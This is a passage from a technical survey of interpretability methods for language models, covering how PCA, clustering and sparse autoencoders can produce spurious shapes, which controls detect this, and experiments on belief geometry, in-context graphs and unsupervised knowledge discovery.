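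The loop matters for the weekday circle, which Engels and colleagues usually saw most clearly in components two and three. Suppose a model held the days as a list from Monday to Sunday, with no return to the start, and each day differed from the one before by a step unrelated to the others. Components two and three would then place the days around a ring in the order Monday, Sunday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday, Friday, Saturday. This is the calendar order with Monday and Sunday swapped, and many readers would accept it as a slightly noisy circle. Two other results would distinguish the list from a true circle. The first component would run steadily from Monday to Sunday and hold 63% of the variance, whereas Engels and colleagues found an intensity direction there. The second component would also have twice the variance of the third, while the two axes of an evenly spaced circle have equal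 variance.

If the walk also drifts steadily in one direction, the first component captures the drift and the others behave like a walk without it. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that as two image classifiers trained, the variance of their weights' paths was spread across components much like that of a random walk with drift. People had been plotting such training paths on their leading components and treating the curves as facts about the networks.

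### Horseshoes and phantom oscillations

A random walk can also have a pull towards the centre, so that x_t = (1 − α)x_{t−1} + ξ_t. The correlation between two points then decays exponentially with the number of steps between them. Karkada and colleagues fitted the same kind of decay to the co-occurrence of months and years, so PCA produces the same horseshoe from a random walk with a weak pull as it does from years. The curve preserves the true order of the points in both cases, but its bend adds no information about history.

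Ecologists knew about the horseshoe effect long before language models existed. If each species on a mountainside lives in a narrow band of altitude, two survey sites that share no species look equally different whether they are one kilometre apart or five. Because the measured difference stops growing with distance, PCA plots the straight gradient as a curve in the plane. The same could happen to a graded variable in a language model if each value shared features only with its near neighbours.

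Shinn (2023) gave the name "phantom oscillations" to waves that PCA finds in data without any. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, trace them to signals that are smooth in time or space, or that are shifted copies of one another. The shifts are easy to work through. Take a signal f(t) with a single bump, and record it many times with slightly different delays δ. Each recording is approximately

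f(t) − δf′(t) + ½δ²f″(t).

Only δ varies between recordings, so the first component is close to the slope f′, which is positive and then negative. The second is close to f″, which is positive, negative and positive again. The components look like waves of increasing frequency, although each recording contains only one bump. The smooth case follows from the argument about months, because PCA components are waves whenever the similarity of two points depends only on the distance between them. If a model's activations change gradually from one token to the next, PCA on a long paragraph should produce such waves even if nothing in the paragraph repeats.

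PCA uses only variances and covariances, which can be the same for very different data. Dyer and Kording illustrate this with a single round cloud, several separate clouds and the outline of a dinosaur, all with identical principal components. They also mention a neuroscience method that looks for rotations, which other researchers have shown can find them where none exist. A circular probe could likewise find circular structure where there is none.

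### Telling a cycle from a walk

The first thing to check is each component's frequency. In phantom oscillations, each component has a different frequency, and slower waves explain more variance. A real circle needs two components with the same frequency, a quarter cycle apart, that explain about the same amount of variance.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, used this signature to argue that a helix they found was not just the shape of a random walk. They trained a network to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as the energy that binds them, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. PCA on the network's vectors for these numbers gave a spiral. The leading components also separated even from odd proton numbers, which is hard to explain as a random walk. A pattern that alternates from one number to the next is the highest-frequency wave possible, and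 in a walk of 118 points it would have less than 1/5,000 of the first component's variance. Their other check, that the network still predicted well with only a few components, is weaker because a few components also hold most of a random walk's variance. When they later measured the helix, they fitted it to the part of the plot that looked most like one.

Another test uses distances in the full space instead of the plot. In a random walk, squared distance grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the squared distance between the first and last of twelve points is eleven times that between neighbours. For months that follow the decay fitted by Karkada and colleagues, squared distance grows until the months are six apart and then shrinks, and December is as close to January as January is to February. The test requires a guess at the order of the values, which for an unnamed variable can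 come from the first component or from links between nearest neighbours.

Moore and Ahmed applied the distance test to the H3N2 influenza virus, which has changed gradually since 1968. Other researchers had mapped its strains in two dimensions according to how differently the immune system responds to them. The squared distance between yearly averages grew roughly linearly with the number of years between them, and Moore and Ahmed concluded that a walk in fewer than ten dimensions was unlikely to have produced the data. They also made artificial data from a walk in 100 dimensions, hid a tenth of the distances and predicted them from maps with different numbers of dimensions. Maps with more than two dimensions did no better than a two-dimensional one. The maps had already used other distances to the same points, which weakened a test that is usually sound.

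A pattern in a PCA plot is less likely to be an artefact if it matches reference points computed separately. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) ran PCA on the outputs of small transformers throughout training. The models could either memorise the regression problems they trained on or learn a general method called ridge regression. The researchers computed the outputs of both ideal solutions and projected them onto the PCA plane without including them in the PCA. The paths of models trained on an intermediate number of problems bent towards ridge regression before turning towards memorisation. The plane's two components held only 27.5% of the variance, so the researchers also measured distances to the ideal solutions outside the plane.

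### Clusters in a featureless cloud

K-means with k = 2 will split a single round cloud in half. Suppose 200 activations, projected on one axis, follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and k-means cuts them near the middle. The two halves have averages of about −0.8 and 0.8, each with a standard deviation of about 0.6. A t-test comparing the averages gives a value of about 19, where 2 is usually enough to call a difference significant. The value is this large because k-means put the low activations in one half and the high ones in the other, even though they all came from one group.

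Statisticians call this double dipping, because the same data both form the groups and test them. Holding out half of the data does not solve the problem. If the cut is chosen using the first 100 activations and then used to label the other 100, the averages of the labelled halves still differ by 1.6 standard deviations, and t is about 13. The halves have different averages however one obtains the cut, so rejecting the hypothesis of equal averages does not show that there are two groups.

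A better comparison uses random points that have no clusters but share the averages and covariances of the real activations. The researcher clusters many such artificial datasets with the same settings and measures how tightly the points sit around their cluster centres. If the real activations form clusters no tighter than the artificial ones, the data do not support separate groups. Some newer tests give valid p-values by calculating how large a difference between groups to expect, given that the algorithm chose those groups. Researchers can also test the clusters against information not used to form them, such as the source of each text.

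Clustering with a distance threshold instead of a chosen k still splits data that has no clusters. At the first-percentile threshold in Rumbelow's method, a typical activation has only about one in a hundred others within that distance, so even a featureless cloud would need something like a hundred regions or more to cover it. A mixture of factor analyzers will also divide one cloud into as many regions as the user requests. To see whether the extra regions describe anything, one can compare how well the mixture and a single analyzer predict held-out activations.

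t-SNE and UMAP can show clusters that are not in the data. Both methods place high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that near neighbours stay close. t-SNE sets a separate distance scale for each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. A tight group and a loose group with the same number of points therefore come out roughly the same size. Both methods give little weight to long distances, so the width of the gap between two clusters means little. When the user sets a low number of neighbours, t-SNE can also split a single cloud of points into several clusters. Anyone who sees a cluster on such a map should check in the original activations that its members are closer to one another than to the points around them. Running k-means on the two-dimensional coordinates is not a substitute for this check, because those coordinates contain the map's distortions.

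### Features from networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and made random versions of each model. One version replaced every weight with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Another did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens at the model's input and output. A third was the published model from before its first training step. As a lower baseline, they also ran the trained model with a fresh random vector for every token, so that no word had a consistent representation.

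The SAEs had 64 features for each dimension of the residual stream, at most 32 of which could be active at a time. Heap and colleagues picked 100 features at random from each SAE. Llama-3.1-70B wrote an explanation of each feature from texts that activated it. Then, given texts with some tokens marked, it used the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature. The score is the AUROC of these judgments.

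For Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the floor stayed near chance. Reconstruction measures were also similar in many settings. In the smallest models the random versions scored lower, which fits an earlier experiment by other researchers in which such scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues repeated a subset of their experiments with SAEs trained on a billion tokens instead of 100 million and got similar results.

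One explanation is that the sparse structure is already in the text. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z lists which few concepts are present and the columns of D are their directions. A random linear layer W turns this into Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but not z, so an SAE can recover the same list. A feature for the word "serendipitous" would then get an accurate but uninteresting explanation in any network that keeps the word's vector distinct. Heap and colleagues also found signs that a small random network with a nonlinear step makes its inputs sparser. They leave open which explanation accounts for the transformer results.

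The trained model did differ in how its features spread over tokens. Heap and colleagues took the texts on which each feature was strongest and calculated the entropy of its activity over distinct tokens. Entropy is zero if the feature responds to a single token, and three bits if it responds equally to eight. It rose from layer to layer in the trained model, whereas features in the random versions stayed tied to one or a few tokens, so Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. Other researchers had found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained transformer than from a random one when the data were chess transcripts. Heap and colleagues suggest that the random language model has an advantage because concepts in language are rare in a way that concepts in chess need not be.

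When a variable has no name, a convincing explanation of a feature is therefore poor evidence that the network learned anything. A feature that responds to many different words in one kind of situation is better evidence.

### Dictionaries that change with the seed

The random seed determines an SAE's initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in this seed. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of features were shared across seeds. SAEs trained with the older penalty on the sum of feature strengths were more stable across seeds than SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active. A feature that appears with one seed and not another is unlikely to be a basic unit of the network, unless each SAE finds only a sample of the units.

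Bhalla and colleagues offer a third explanation for the disagreement, that the SAEs tile the same manifold in different places. This is right in principle, but how much it explains depends on the manifold's dimension. If two SAEs each cover a circle with ten evenly spaced features, no feature is more than 18° from its nearest counterpart. The cosine between them is then at least 0.95, and almost any matching rule would count them as the same feature. With five features per circle, the cosine is still at least 0.81. Different tilings of weekdays, months and other simple loops therefore cannot account for much disagreement unless the features are very widely spaced.

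Two SAEs can describe the same manifold with features that don't match, and this is more likely in higher dimensions. Suppose the manifold is the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions, and each SAE places 100 features on it at random. Two random directions in ten dimensions have a cosine above 0.7 about once in 120 pairs, so only a little over half of one SAE's features would have a match above 0.7 in the other. To distinguish this from real instability, one can compare the subspaces that groups of features span, or the activation strengths of whole groups on the same tokens, which is where Bhalla and colleagues did find agreement.

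### Controls as procedures

Shuffling the labels tests whether a supervised fit would have found its shape anyway. The researcher fits the shape to labelled activations and measures the error on activations held out from the fit. The next step is to reassign the labels at random, repeat everything and compare the errors. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, a revised version of *Shape Happens*, did this for each of their tasks. They report −log S, where S is the normalised error, so a higher score means a better fit:

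| Task and model | True labels | Shuffled labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date, Llama-3.2-3B | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| Date, Qwen2.5-3B | 2.93 | 0.86 |
| Date, Gemma-2-2B | 2.37 | 0.81 |
| Time of day, Llama-3.2-3B | 1.21 | 0.99 |
| Time of day, Qwen2.5-3B | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| Time of day, Gemma-2-2B | 1.15 | 0.68 |

The fit for dates gets much worse when the labels are wrong. For the time of day, the true labels do hardly better than shuffled ones in Qwen and only slightly better in Llama. Yet Tiblias and colleagues found that a circle ranked first among the candidate shapes in both models, by a statistically significant margin, so a shape can rank first and still fit badly. These activations came from the end of the prompt, and the circle was clear at the token where the time appeared. When the prompt sorts dates only into warm and cold months, the dates form two clusters, and nearly every candidate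 shape fits them equally well.

Shuffling the labels rules out a shape made by the analysis, but not one inherited from word statistics, because shuffling destroys that too. The number of values also limits how strong the result can be. For the seven weekdays, shuffling can never give odds better than the one in 360 counted earlier. Without labels, one can instead shuffle each column of the activation table separately, which keeps the spread of every coordinate but destroys the relations between them. Components that don't exceed their counterparts in the shuffled table are probably noise. Random walks pass this check easily, so a second null model should be a simulated walk with as many points as the real data.

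Out-of-sample PCA addresses the apparent dominance of the first component in a random walk. Moore and Ahmed run PCA on the first half of the sequence, project the second half onto the resulting components and measure the variance along each. In a walk that moved equally in 100 dimensions, this dominance largely disappeared, and averaging over short stretches of the second half made the variances nearly equal. In a walk that moved ten times as far in 14 of its dimensions as in the others, the procedure recovered those 14.

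The test has to hold out values of the variable, because new sentences about the same twelve months would repeat the same arrangement. With seven weekdays, the test can fit the plane to Monday through Saturday and then project Sunday onto it. If the days form a walk, the step to Sunday is perpendicular to everything before it, so Sunday lands on top of Saturday. If they form a true circle, Sunday lands in the gap between Saturday and Monday. This test rules out a ring that PCA made from a walk, but not a ring learned from word counts.

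Shapes found by clustering SAE features can be compared with shapes from random groups of features. For each cluster, one draws many random groups of the same size whose features are active about as often, reconstructs the activations from each group, and applies the same PCA and score. This can rule out shapes that the reconstruction, the score or the viewer's eye would produce from any group of features. If someone judges the plots by eye, the random groups should be mixed in without labels. Random features are rarely active on the same token, so their points tend to lie along separate spokes, which may make the comparison too easy. A harder comparison clusters the features of an SAE trained on a random network. Tiblias and colleagues used random subspaces as the comparison for an intervention. Noise in a two-dimensional subspace found by their method lowered the model's accuracy, while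 the same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect.

Searching an untrained network tests how much of a result comes from the architecture and the input. The researcher runs the whole search, with the same texts and settings, on the trained network and on at least two random versions of it. In the first version, the weekday names get random vectors, so a ring in calendar order should appear only by chance. The second version keeps the trained embeddings and randomizes only the layers, so a ring already present in the embeddings may pass through in distorted form. A ring that appears in the second version but not the first was in the embeddings, and the layers didn't need to learn it. A ring found only in the trained network came from training, but it could still reflect only word statistics. Running the same analysis on word vectors calculated from co-occurrence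 counts alone tests for that.

The simplest control is to repeat the search with new seeds, by retraining the SAE, restarting the clustering or reordering the activations, and check whether the same subspace returns, rather than the same label or individual features. It is also the easiest control to overrate, because it rules out accidents of a single run but not artifacts that the method produces every time. For example, a random walk will give the same arch with every seed.

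None of these controls tests whether the shape is an artifact of the researcher's choice of tokens. To test that, researchers can project every token in a large sample of ordinary text onto the plane found with the word list or template, measure how much of the variance there comes from the chosen words, and see which other tokens fall on the curve. If unrelated tokens fill the plane evenly, the ring exists only among the chosen words. If the other tokens along the ring are holidays, seasons and school terms, the shape is not just a product of the list.

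## Experiments in which the true variable is known

Null models show what a search returns when there is nothing to find. To test whether a search can find a variable that is there, researchers need a network that tracks a variable they already know. They either train a small network on data generated from the variable, or give a large model a prompt whose continuation depends on it. This is a harder test than the artificial manifolds used to check SAEs, because the network has to form the shape itself instead of having researchers write it into the activations. Some of these experiments used the known variable to locate the shape, so they show that the variable is in the activations but not that a search without labels would have found it.

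### Numbers on a circle

In modular addition with seven numbers, 5 + 6 = 4, as on a clock with seven hours. In 2022, Liu and colleagues trained small networks on such sums and ran PCA on the embeddings of the numbers. In their plot, which Kitouni and colleagues reproduce, the embeddings lie on a circle in the plane of the first two components.

To see how the network uses the circle, one can choose a grid of points in this plane, turn each point back into an activation and record the network's answer. The answers divide the plane into slices, like a pie. The network averages the vectors of the two numbers and outputs the label of the slice that contains the average. With seven numbers, the average of 1 and 3 points towards 2, while the average of 5 and 6 points towards 5.5, directly opposite 2. Both pairs sum to 4 modulo 7, so their slices need the same label. Fourteen slices, with the same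 label on opposite slices, give the right answer for every pair.

This is the cleanest success for a search without labels, because PCA found the right variable and the network computes with it. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues also recovered the algorithm of such a network from its activations and neurons. But the test was easy because the network does only one task and each embedding represents only one number, so no other variable can displace the circle from the leading components. The result also may not carry over to large models, as the month circle in Llama-3.1-8B showed.

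### Known physics and known boards

Kitouni and colleagues applied the same approach to nuclear physics, where part of the answer is known. They trained the network whose embeddings form the helix described earlier on up to ten properties of 3,363 nuclei. They also ran PCA on its last layer before the output, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the activations, and compared the components with the terms physicists use to calculate binding energy.

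The standard formula, from 1935, includes a volume term proportional to the total number of particles and a pairing term that depends on whether the numbers of protons and neutrons are even or odd. The first component resembled the volume term, and the seventh the pairing term. The fifth had a staircase pattern that isn't in the formula but resembled a later correction for nuclei with certain "magic" numbers of protons or neutrons.

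These matches differ in strength. Kitouni and colleagues measured similarity by the cosine between a component and a physics term across all nuclei. If the total number of particles A is spread evenly from zero upwards, the cosine between the formula's volume term, proportional to A, and its surface term, proportional to A^(2/3), is 0.99. A high cosine therefore can't distinguish one steadily rising term from another. A match to an alternating or staircase pattern is much more specific, although Kitouni and colleagues show only a few examples and had many pairs to choose from.

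The structure also depended on what the network was trained to predict. The helix appeared only in networks that predicted binding energy, while the split between even and odd numbers was strongest in those that predicted separation energies. A network trained on values calculated from the formula, rather than on measurements, gave a similar spiral. This suggests that the helix reflects the physics in the data rather than a tendency of the architecture.

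Kitouni and colleagues then trained networks on between 10% and 90% of the data. All of them fitted their training data well, but the ones that predicted unseen nuclei better also had the numbers in a more consistent order along the first component and a clearer split between even and odd. Having more training data could explain both differences. In the last experiment, which came closest to discovering something new, a program that searches for equations turned the network's components into a formula that was more accurate than the 1935 one but harder to interpret.

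Chess and Othello provide much longer lists of known variables. A transformer trained on game transcripts is given only the moves, but researchers can use the rules to work out the board after each move and check which SAE features track the state of a square. In chess, 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece give 736 properties of the form "a white knight is on f3" (excluding pawns on the first and last ranks). If a feature is active in 80 of the 100 positions with a white knight on f3, and in 20 others, its precision and recall are both 0.8. As noted earlier, SAEs recovered much more from a trained chess model than from a random one. But this scoring method uses the list of properties to pick the best feature for each. A person without the list would have to recognise the same features by reading positions. The score also ignores features that match nothing on the list.

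### Beliefs about a hidden state

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, generated sequences that depend on a variable no single token reveals. They used a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits tokens with probabilities that depend on the state. One of their processes, Mess3, has three states and three tokens, A, B and C, and each state emits one of the tokens more often than the other two.

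Anyone who sees only the tokens can't know the state, but Bayes' rule gives the probability of each. If η is the current list of probabilities, the list after seeing token x is

η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)**1**),

where entry (i, j) of the matrix T^(x) is the probability of moving from state i to state j and emitting x, and **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the process stays in its state 70% of the time and moves to each of the others 15% of the time, and then emits the new state's favourite token with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.2. An observer who starts with (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and sees A moves to (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). If B comes next, the belief becomes (0.32, 0.51, 0.17).

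Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. Each token maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted copy nearer one corner, and the next token does the same to that copy. The set of all possible beliefs is therefore a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next token in such sequences and looked for this fractal in the 64 dimensions of its residual stream. They found a plane in which the activations closely reproduced the fractal.

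They found the plane by regression from the activations to the known beliefs, so their method is a supervised probe. But their controls rule out the possibility that the regression itself produced the fractal. A regression fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training.

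Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) later found the belief fractal without using the labels. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, they ran PCA on a one-layer transformer trained on the same kind of data, and the fractal appeared in the final activations. In some cases they rotated the axes slightly to match the theory. PCA also showed a second, clearly different fractal halfway through the layer.

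The second fractal comes from how attention works. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one as a weighted sum, so it can't apply Bayes' rule one token at a time. Piotrowski and colleagues showed that the head starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each token, which shrinks with the token's distance. In the example above, the correction shrinks by a factor of 0.55 per step, and the sum for A then B is (0.35, 0.53, 0.13), close to the correct belief. But after a long run of A's, the sum gives state one a probability of 0.93, when the correct value is 0.82. The second half of the layer corrects such errors.

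The second fractal is an intermediate step in calculating a variable in the world. Someone who found it without knowing how the data was generated could reasonably have looked for such a variable that the fractal represents.

The Mess3 fractal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model needs the belief to predict the next token. In the example, the probability that the next token is A is 0.26 plus 0.22 times the belief in state one, so the three next-token probabilities contain the same information as the belief. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process that emits two random bits followed by a third, which is 1 when the first two differ and 0 otherwise. An observer who starts partway through the sequence has to work out which bits are random, and many different beliefs lead to the same next-token prediction. Any two bits are uncorrelated, so the theory that explains the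 shape of the months by counting which words occur near each other would predict no shape here.

The transformer still represented the beliefs, but Shai and colleagues could recover them only by combining the activations of all its layers, so a search of the final layer alone would have missed them. The distances between its representations matched the distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-token predictions. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the regression was fitted to the true beliefs. But this is good evidence that a transformer can represent a hidden variable that cannot be derived from pairwise co-occurrence.

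Later work has extended this to several variables and to large models. A joint belief about two variables, one with three possible states and one with four, needs twelve probabilities. If the variables are independent, seven are enough, three for the first and four for the second. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers store the separate factors. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studies two agents that respond to each other. It proves that beliefs about the two remain separable if they start uncorrelated, and its trained transformers represented each agent's beliefs separately. Separate representations help methods that search for one subspace per variable, such as Huang and Hahn's.

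*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tests models that were not trained on such processes. The researchers prompted Qwen3.5-9B and other language models with only tokens from a hidden Markov model. Linear probes, again trained with labels, recovered the belief geometry on held-out tokens much better than they recovered random or shuffled beliefs. For every process except Mess3, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities did.

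### Graphs learned from a prompt

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, used a search without labels. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid and produced a long sequence by stepping repeatedly from one word to a random neighbour. Llama-3.1-8B gradually learned to continue the sequence with valid neighbours, although its training could not have taught it the arrangement. Park and colleagues averaged each word's activations over a recent stretch of the prompt and ran PCA on the averages. With enough text, the words formed the grid in the first two components, and words that had been placed on a ring instead formed a ring.

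Park and colleagues measured this by adding up the squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring words, a quantity known as Dirichlet energy. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. They took this as a sign that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to make predictions.

Next, they put the seven weekdays on a ring in a shuffled order. The model learned to follow the new order, but the first two components still showed the calendar ring, and the planted ring appeared in components three and four. A search that kept only the first two components would have found the calendar ring, which the task didn't need, and missed the planted one.

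According to the theory of word counts, the second harmonic of the calendar ring should also occupy components three and four. It puts days that are three apart next to each other, so it could be mistaken for a planted ring with that order. Only one of the 23 ring orders in which no calendar neighbours touch is this one, so the planted ring is unlikely to match it by chance. Plotting the same components before the model has seen any of the walk would rule out this confusion.

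Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, proposed that the model needs no map. Some attention heads copy information about the previous token into the current one. Others, called induction heads, find earlier occurrences of the current word and copy whatever followed it. Any word that has followed "apple" in the walk is a neighbour of "apple", so copying always gives a valid answer. Arditi tested this on the grid by switching off groups of the model's 1,024 heads:

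| Heads switched off | Approximate accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

Switching off the induction heads left the grid visible in the PCA plot, but switching off the previous-token heads destroyed it. Arditi proposes that each word's activation picks up part of the activation of the previous word, which is always a neighbour on the grid. To show that this is enough to produce the grid, he gave 16 words random vectors and added to each word the average of its neighbours' vectors. After this single step, PCA showed a clear grid.

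For a ring, the algebra used earlier for the months explains this. Averaging the two neighbours of each point multiplies a wave with k cycles by cos(2πk/n), where n is the number of words, so adding that average to the point multiplies the wave by 1 + cos(2πk/n). The slowest wave therefore grows most. With ten words, one step raises the first two components' expected share of the variance from 22% to 60%, and the words appear in ring order when plotted on these components.

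Arditi acknowledges that real heads transform what they copy and that mixing alone doesn't explain why the grid appears only late in the prompt. The grid may affect the output even if copying produced it. In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome (2026) removed the three-dimensional subspace that held the grid, and accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing a random subspace had no effect. With the top 32 previous-token heads also switched off, removing the subspace lowered accuracy from 28% to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected by chance. The blog post tested only one arrangement of words on ten prompts, but the drop is large. The two accounts are compatible if copying creates the grid and later layers use some of the information in it.

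Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that the model both copies and infers structure. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring, using the same 16 words for both, and PCA showed the two graphs in perpendicular subspaces. They think copying would have produced a single blended shape.

This doesn't follow, because PCA axes are always perpendicular and simple mixing can also separate two graphs. For example, seven words can be placed on two rings, one in the order 1 to 7 and one linking words three places apart. If the average of its four neighbours' vectors is added to each word's random vector, then by the algebra above the second ring appears in components one and two, with 61% of the variance, and the first ring in components three and four, with 31%. Kowalyshyn and colleagues also report that a normalised version of the Dirichlet energy rose from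 0.785 with a short context to 0.828 with a long one, although by their own account it should fall.

Their interventions are more informative. Replacing the last token's activation in a ring prompt with one from a grid prompt shifted the predictions towards grid neighbours, even for pairs that had never occurred in the ring prompt. But the grid prompt could have contained those pairs, so the activation may have carried information copied from that prompt. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations recovered about 45% of the preference for the grid, while random vectors and vectors computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect. This shows that a general signal for "grid" or "ring" affects the output, but it doesn't show that the model represents either graph as a map.

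*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models often can't use the map for more than the next step. As the prompt gets longer, their activations match the graph better, but the models often fail when they have to use its structure several tokens after the walk has ended. PCA reliably recovered the planted graph, but the graph's role in the model may be quite limited.

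### Searching for what a model believes

The most ambitious target for a search without labels has been what a model takes to be true, as distinct from what it says. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that they call contrast-consistent search (CCS). They turn each yes–no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the activations for both. They subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from the first and the average of all the "No" activations from the second, so that the words themselves no longer separate the two groups. Then they train a probe p, which gives each statement a probability of being true, to minimise the average over all questions of

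[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²,

where x⁺ is the "Yes" statement and x⁻ is the "No" statement. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy both conditions.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tests contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels, on six models and ten data sets. Leaving out one model that had trained on most of the data, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (adjusted to be half yes and half no) and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Adding wrongly answered questions to the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS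 doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", so the paper scores it both ways and keeps the better result.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the conditions don't single out truth. For any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of words, some probe achieves the best possible loss. If h is 1 for questions with the feature and 0 for the others, a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes the first term zero, because the probabilities add up to 1, and the second term zero, because one of them is always 0. Training can't reach a probe for every feature, but the loss doesn't favour truth among those it can reach.

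Farquhar and colleagues added rival features to their prompts. In the simplest experiment, they gave the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla film reviews and asked whether each was positive or negative. They added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. CCS, PCA and k-means had all classified the reviews well without these words, but accuracy fell to 50%, the level of guessing, when the words were added. PCA and k-means mostly separated the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts instead, as did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values.

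A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, which was randomly positive or negative for each review. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as always giving the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism, and included examples. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers for companies and correct answers for other topics. PCA and k-means still classified the companies well, but the activations formed clusters by Alice's opinion as well as by topic. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not track Alice's beliefs themselves. In the film reviews, for example, a probe could just detect whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice.

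This is the same problem as with the circle behind the first component. If Alice's random opinion accounts for more variance than the correct answer, PCA puts it first, and dividing the questions along that component matches the correct answer only half the time. In the plots by Farquhar and colleagues, the reviews likewise group mainly by the planted feature and less strongly by sentiment. A search returns the most prominent variable, and the researcher needs labels to notice when it isn't the one they wanted.

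CCS also agreed with PCA more often than two unrelated methods with the same accuracies would. Since PCA ignores the consistency conditions, most of CCS's success probably came from contrasting the two statements, and little from those conditions. The prompt affected the results even without a planted feature. On a data set of common misconceptions, telling Chinchilla to interpret the questions literally improved the results, especially for PCA and k-means. The researchers needed the correct answers to see that this prompt was better, so they had no principled way to choose it beforehand.

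One fix is to remove prominent features before probing. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes clustering the activations and normalising each cluster separately. If Banana and Shed prompts form two clusters, this removes the difference between them. But the most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge either.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces a newer method that searches for labels that are coherent according to the model, and tests it on a task designed to make it fail. The task counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, but the prompt asked Llama 70B only which poem was better. The method performed at chance. This was expected, since nothing would lead a model to associate the sun with quality, but it shows that these methods can recover only distinctions that are already prominent in the model.

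*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026) reported that prominent distractions lowered the accuracy of every method tested, including some that train on labels for easier examples. Agreement with the user's opinion was a stronger distraction than punctuation or grammatical tense. In a set of online comments, the prompt asked about sexually explicit content, but nearly all the methods matched the labels for toxicity about as well as the labels for explicit content, or better.

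## Testing by intervention whether the model uses the shape

A shape in the activations affects a model's output only if later layers use it. Researchers test this with activation patching, in which they replace part of an activation with the value it would have on another prompt and check whether the answer changes to match. They have run several rounds of these experiments on the weekday and month circles since 2024, and the later rounds overturned some of the earlier conclusions.

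### Moving the starting day

Engels and colleagues wrote prompts that require arithmetic on weekdays or months. A weekday prompt reads "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Seven starting days and offsets of one to seven days give 49 prompts, and twelve starting months and offsets of one to twelve months give 144. An answer counted as correct if the right name had the highest score among the seven days or twelve months.

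| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing, on average | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has both circles but does no better than guessing at the arithmetic, so having a circle is not enough for a model to calculate with it. Llama and Mistral could do arithmetic with months, but they failed when the same kind of arithmetic was written with plain numbers, as in 5 + 3 (mod 7).

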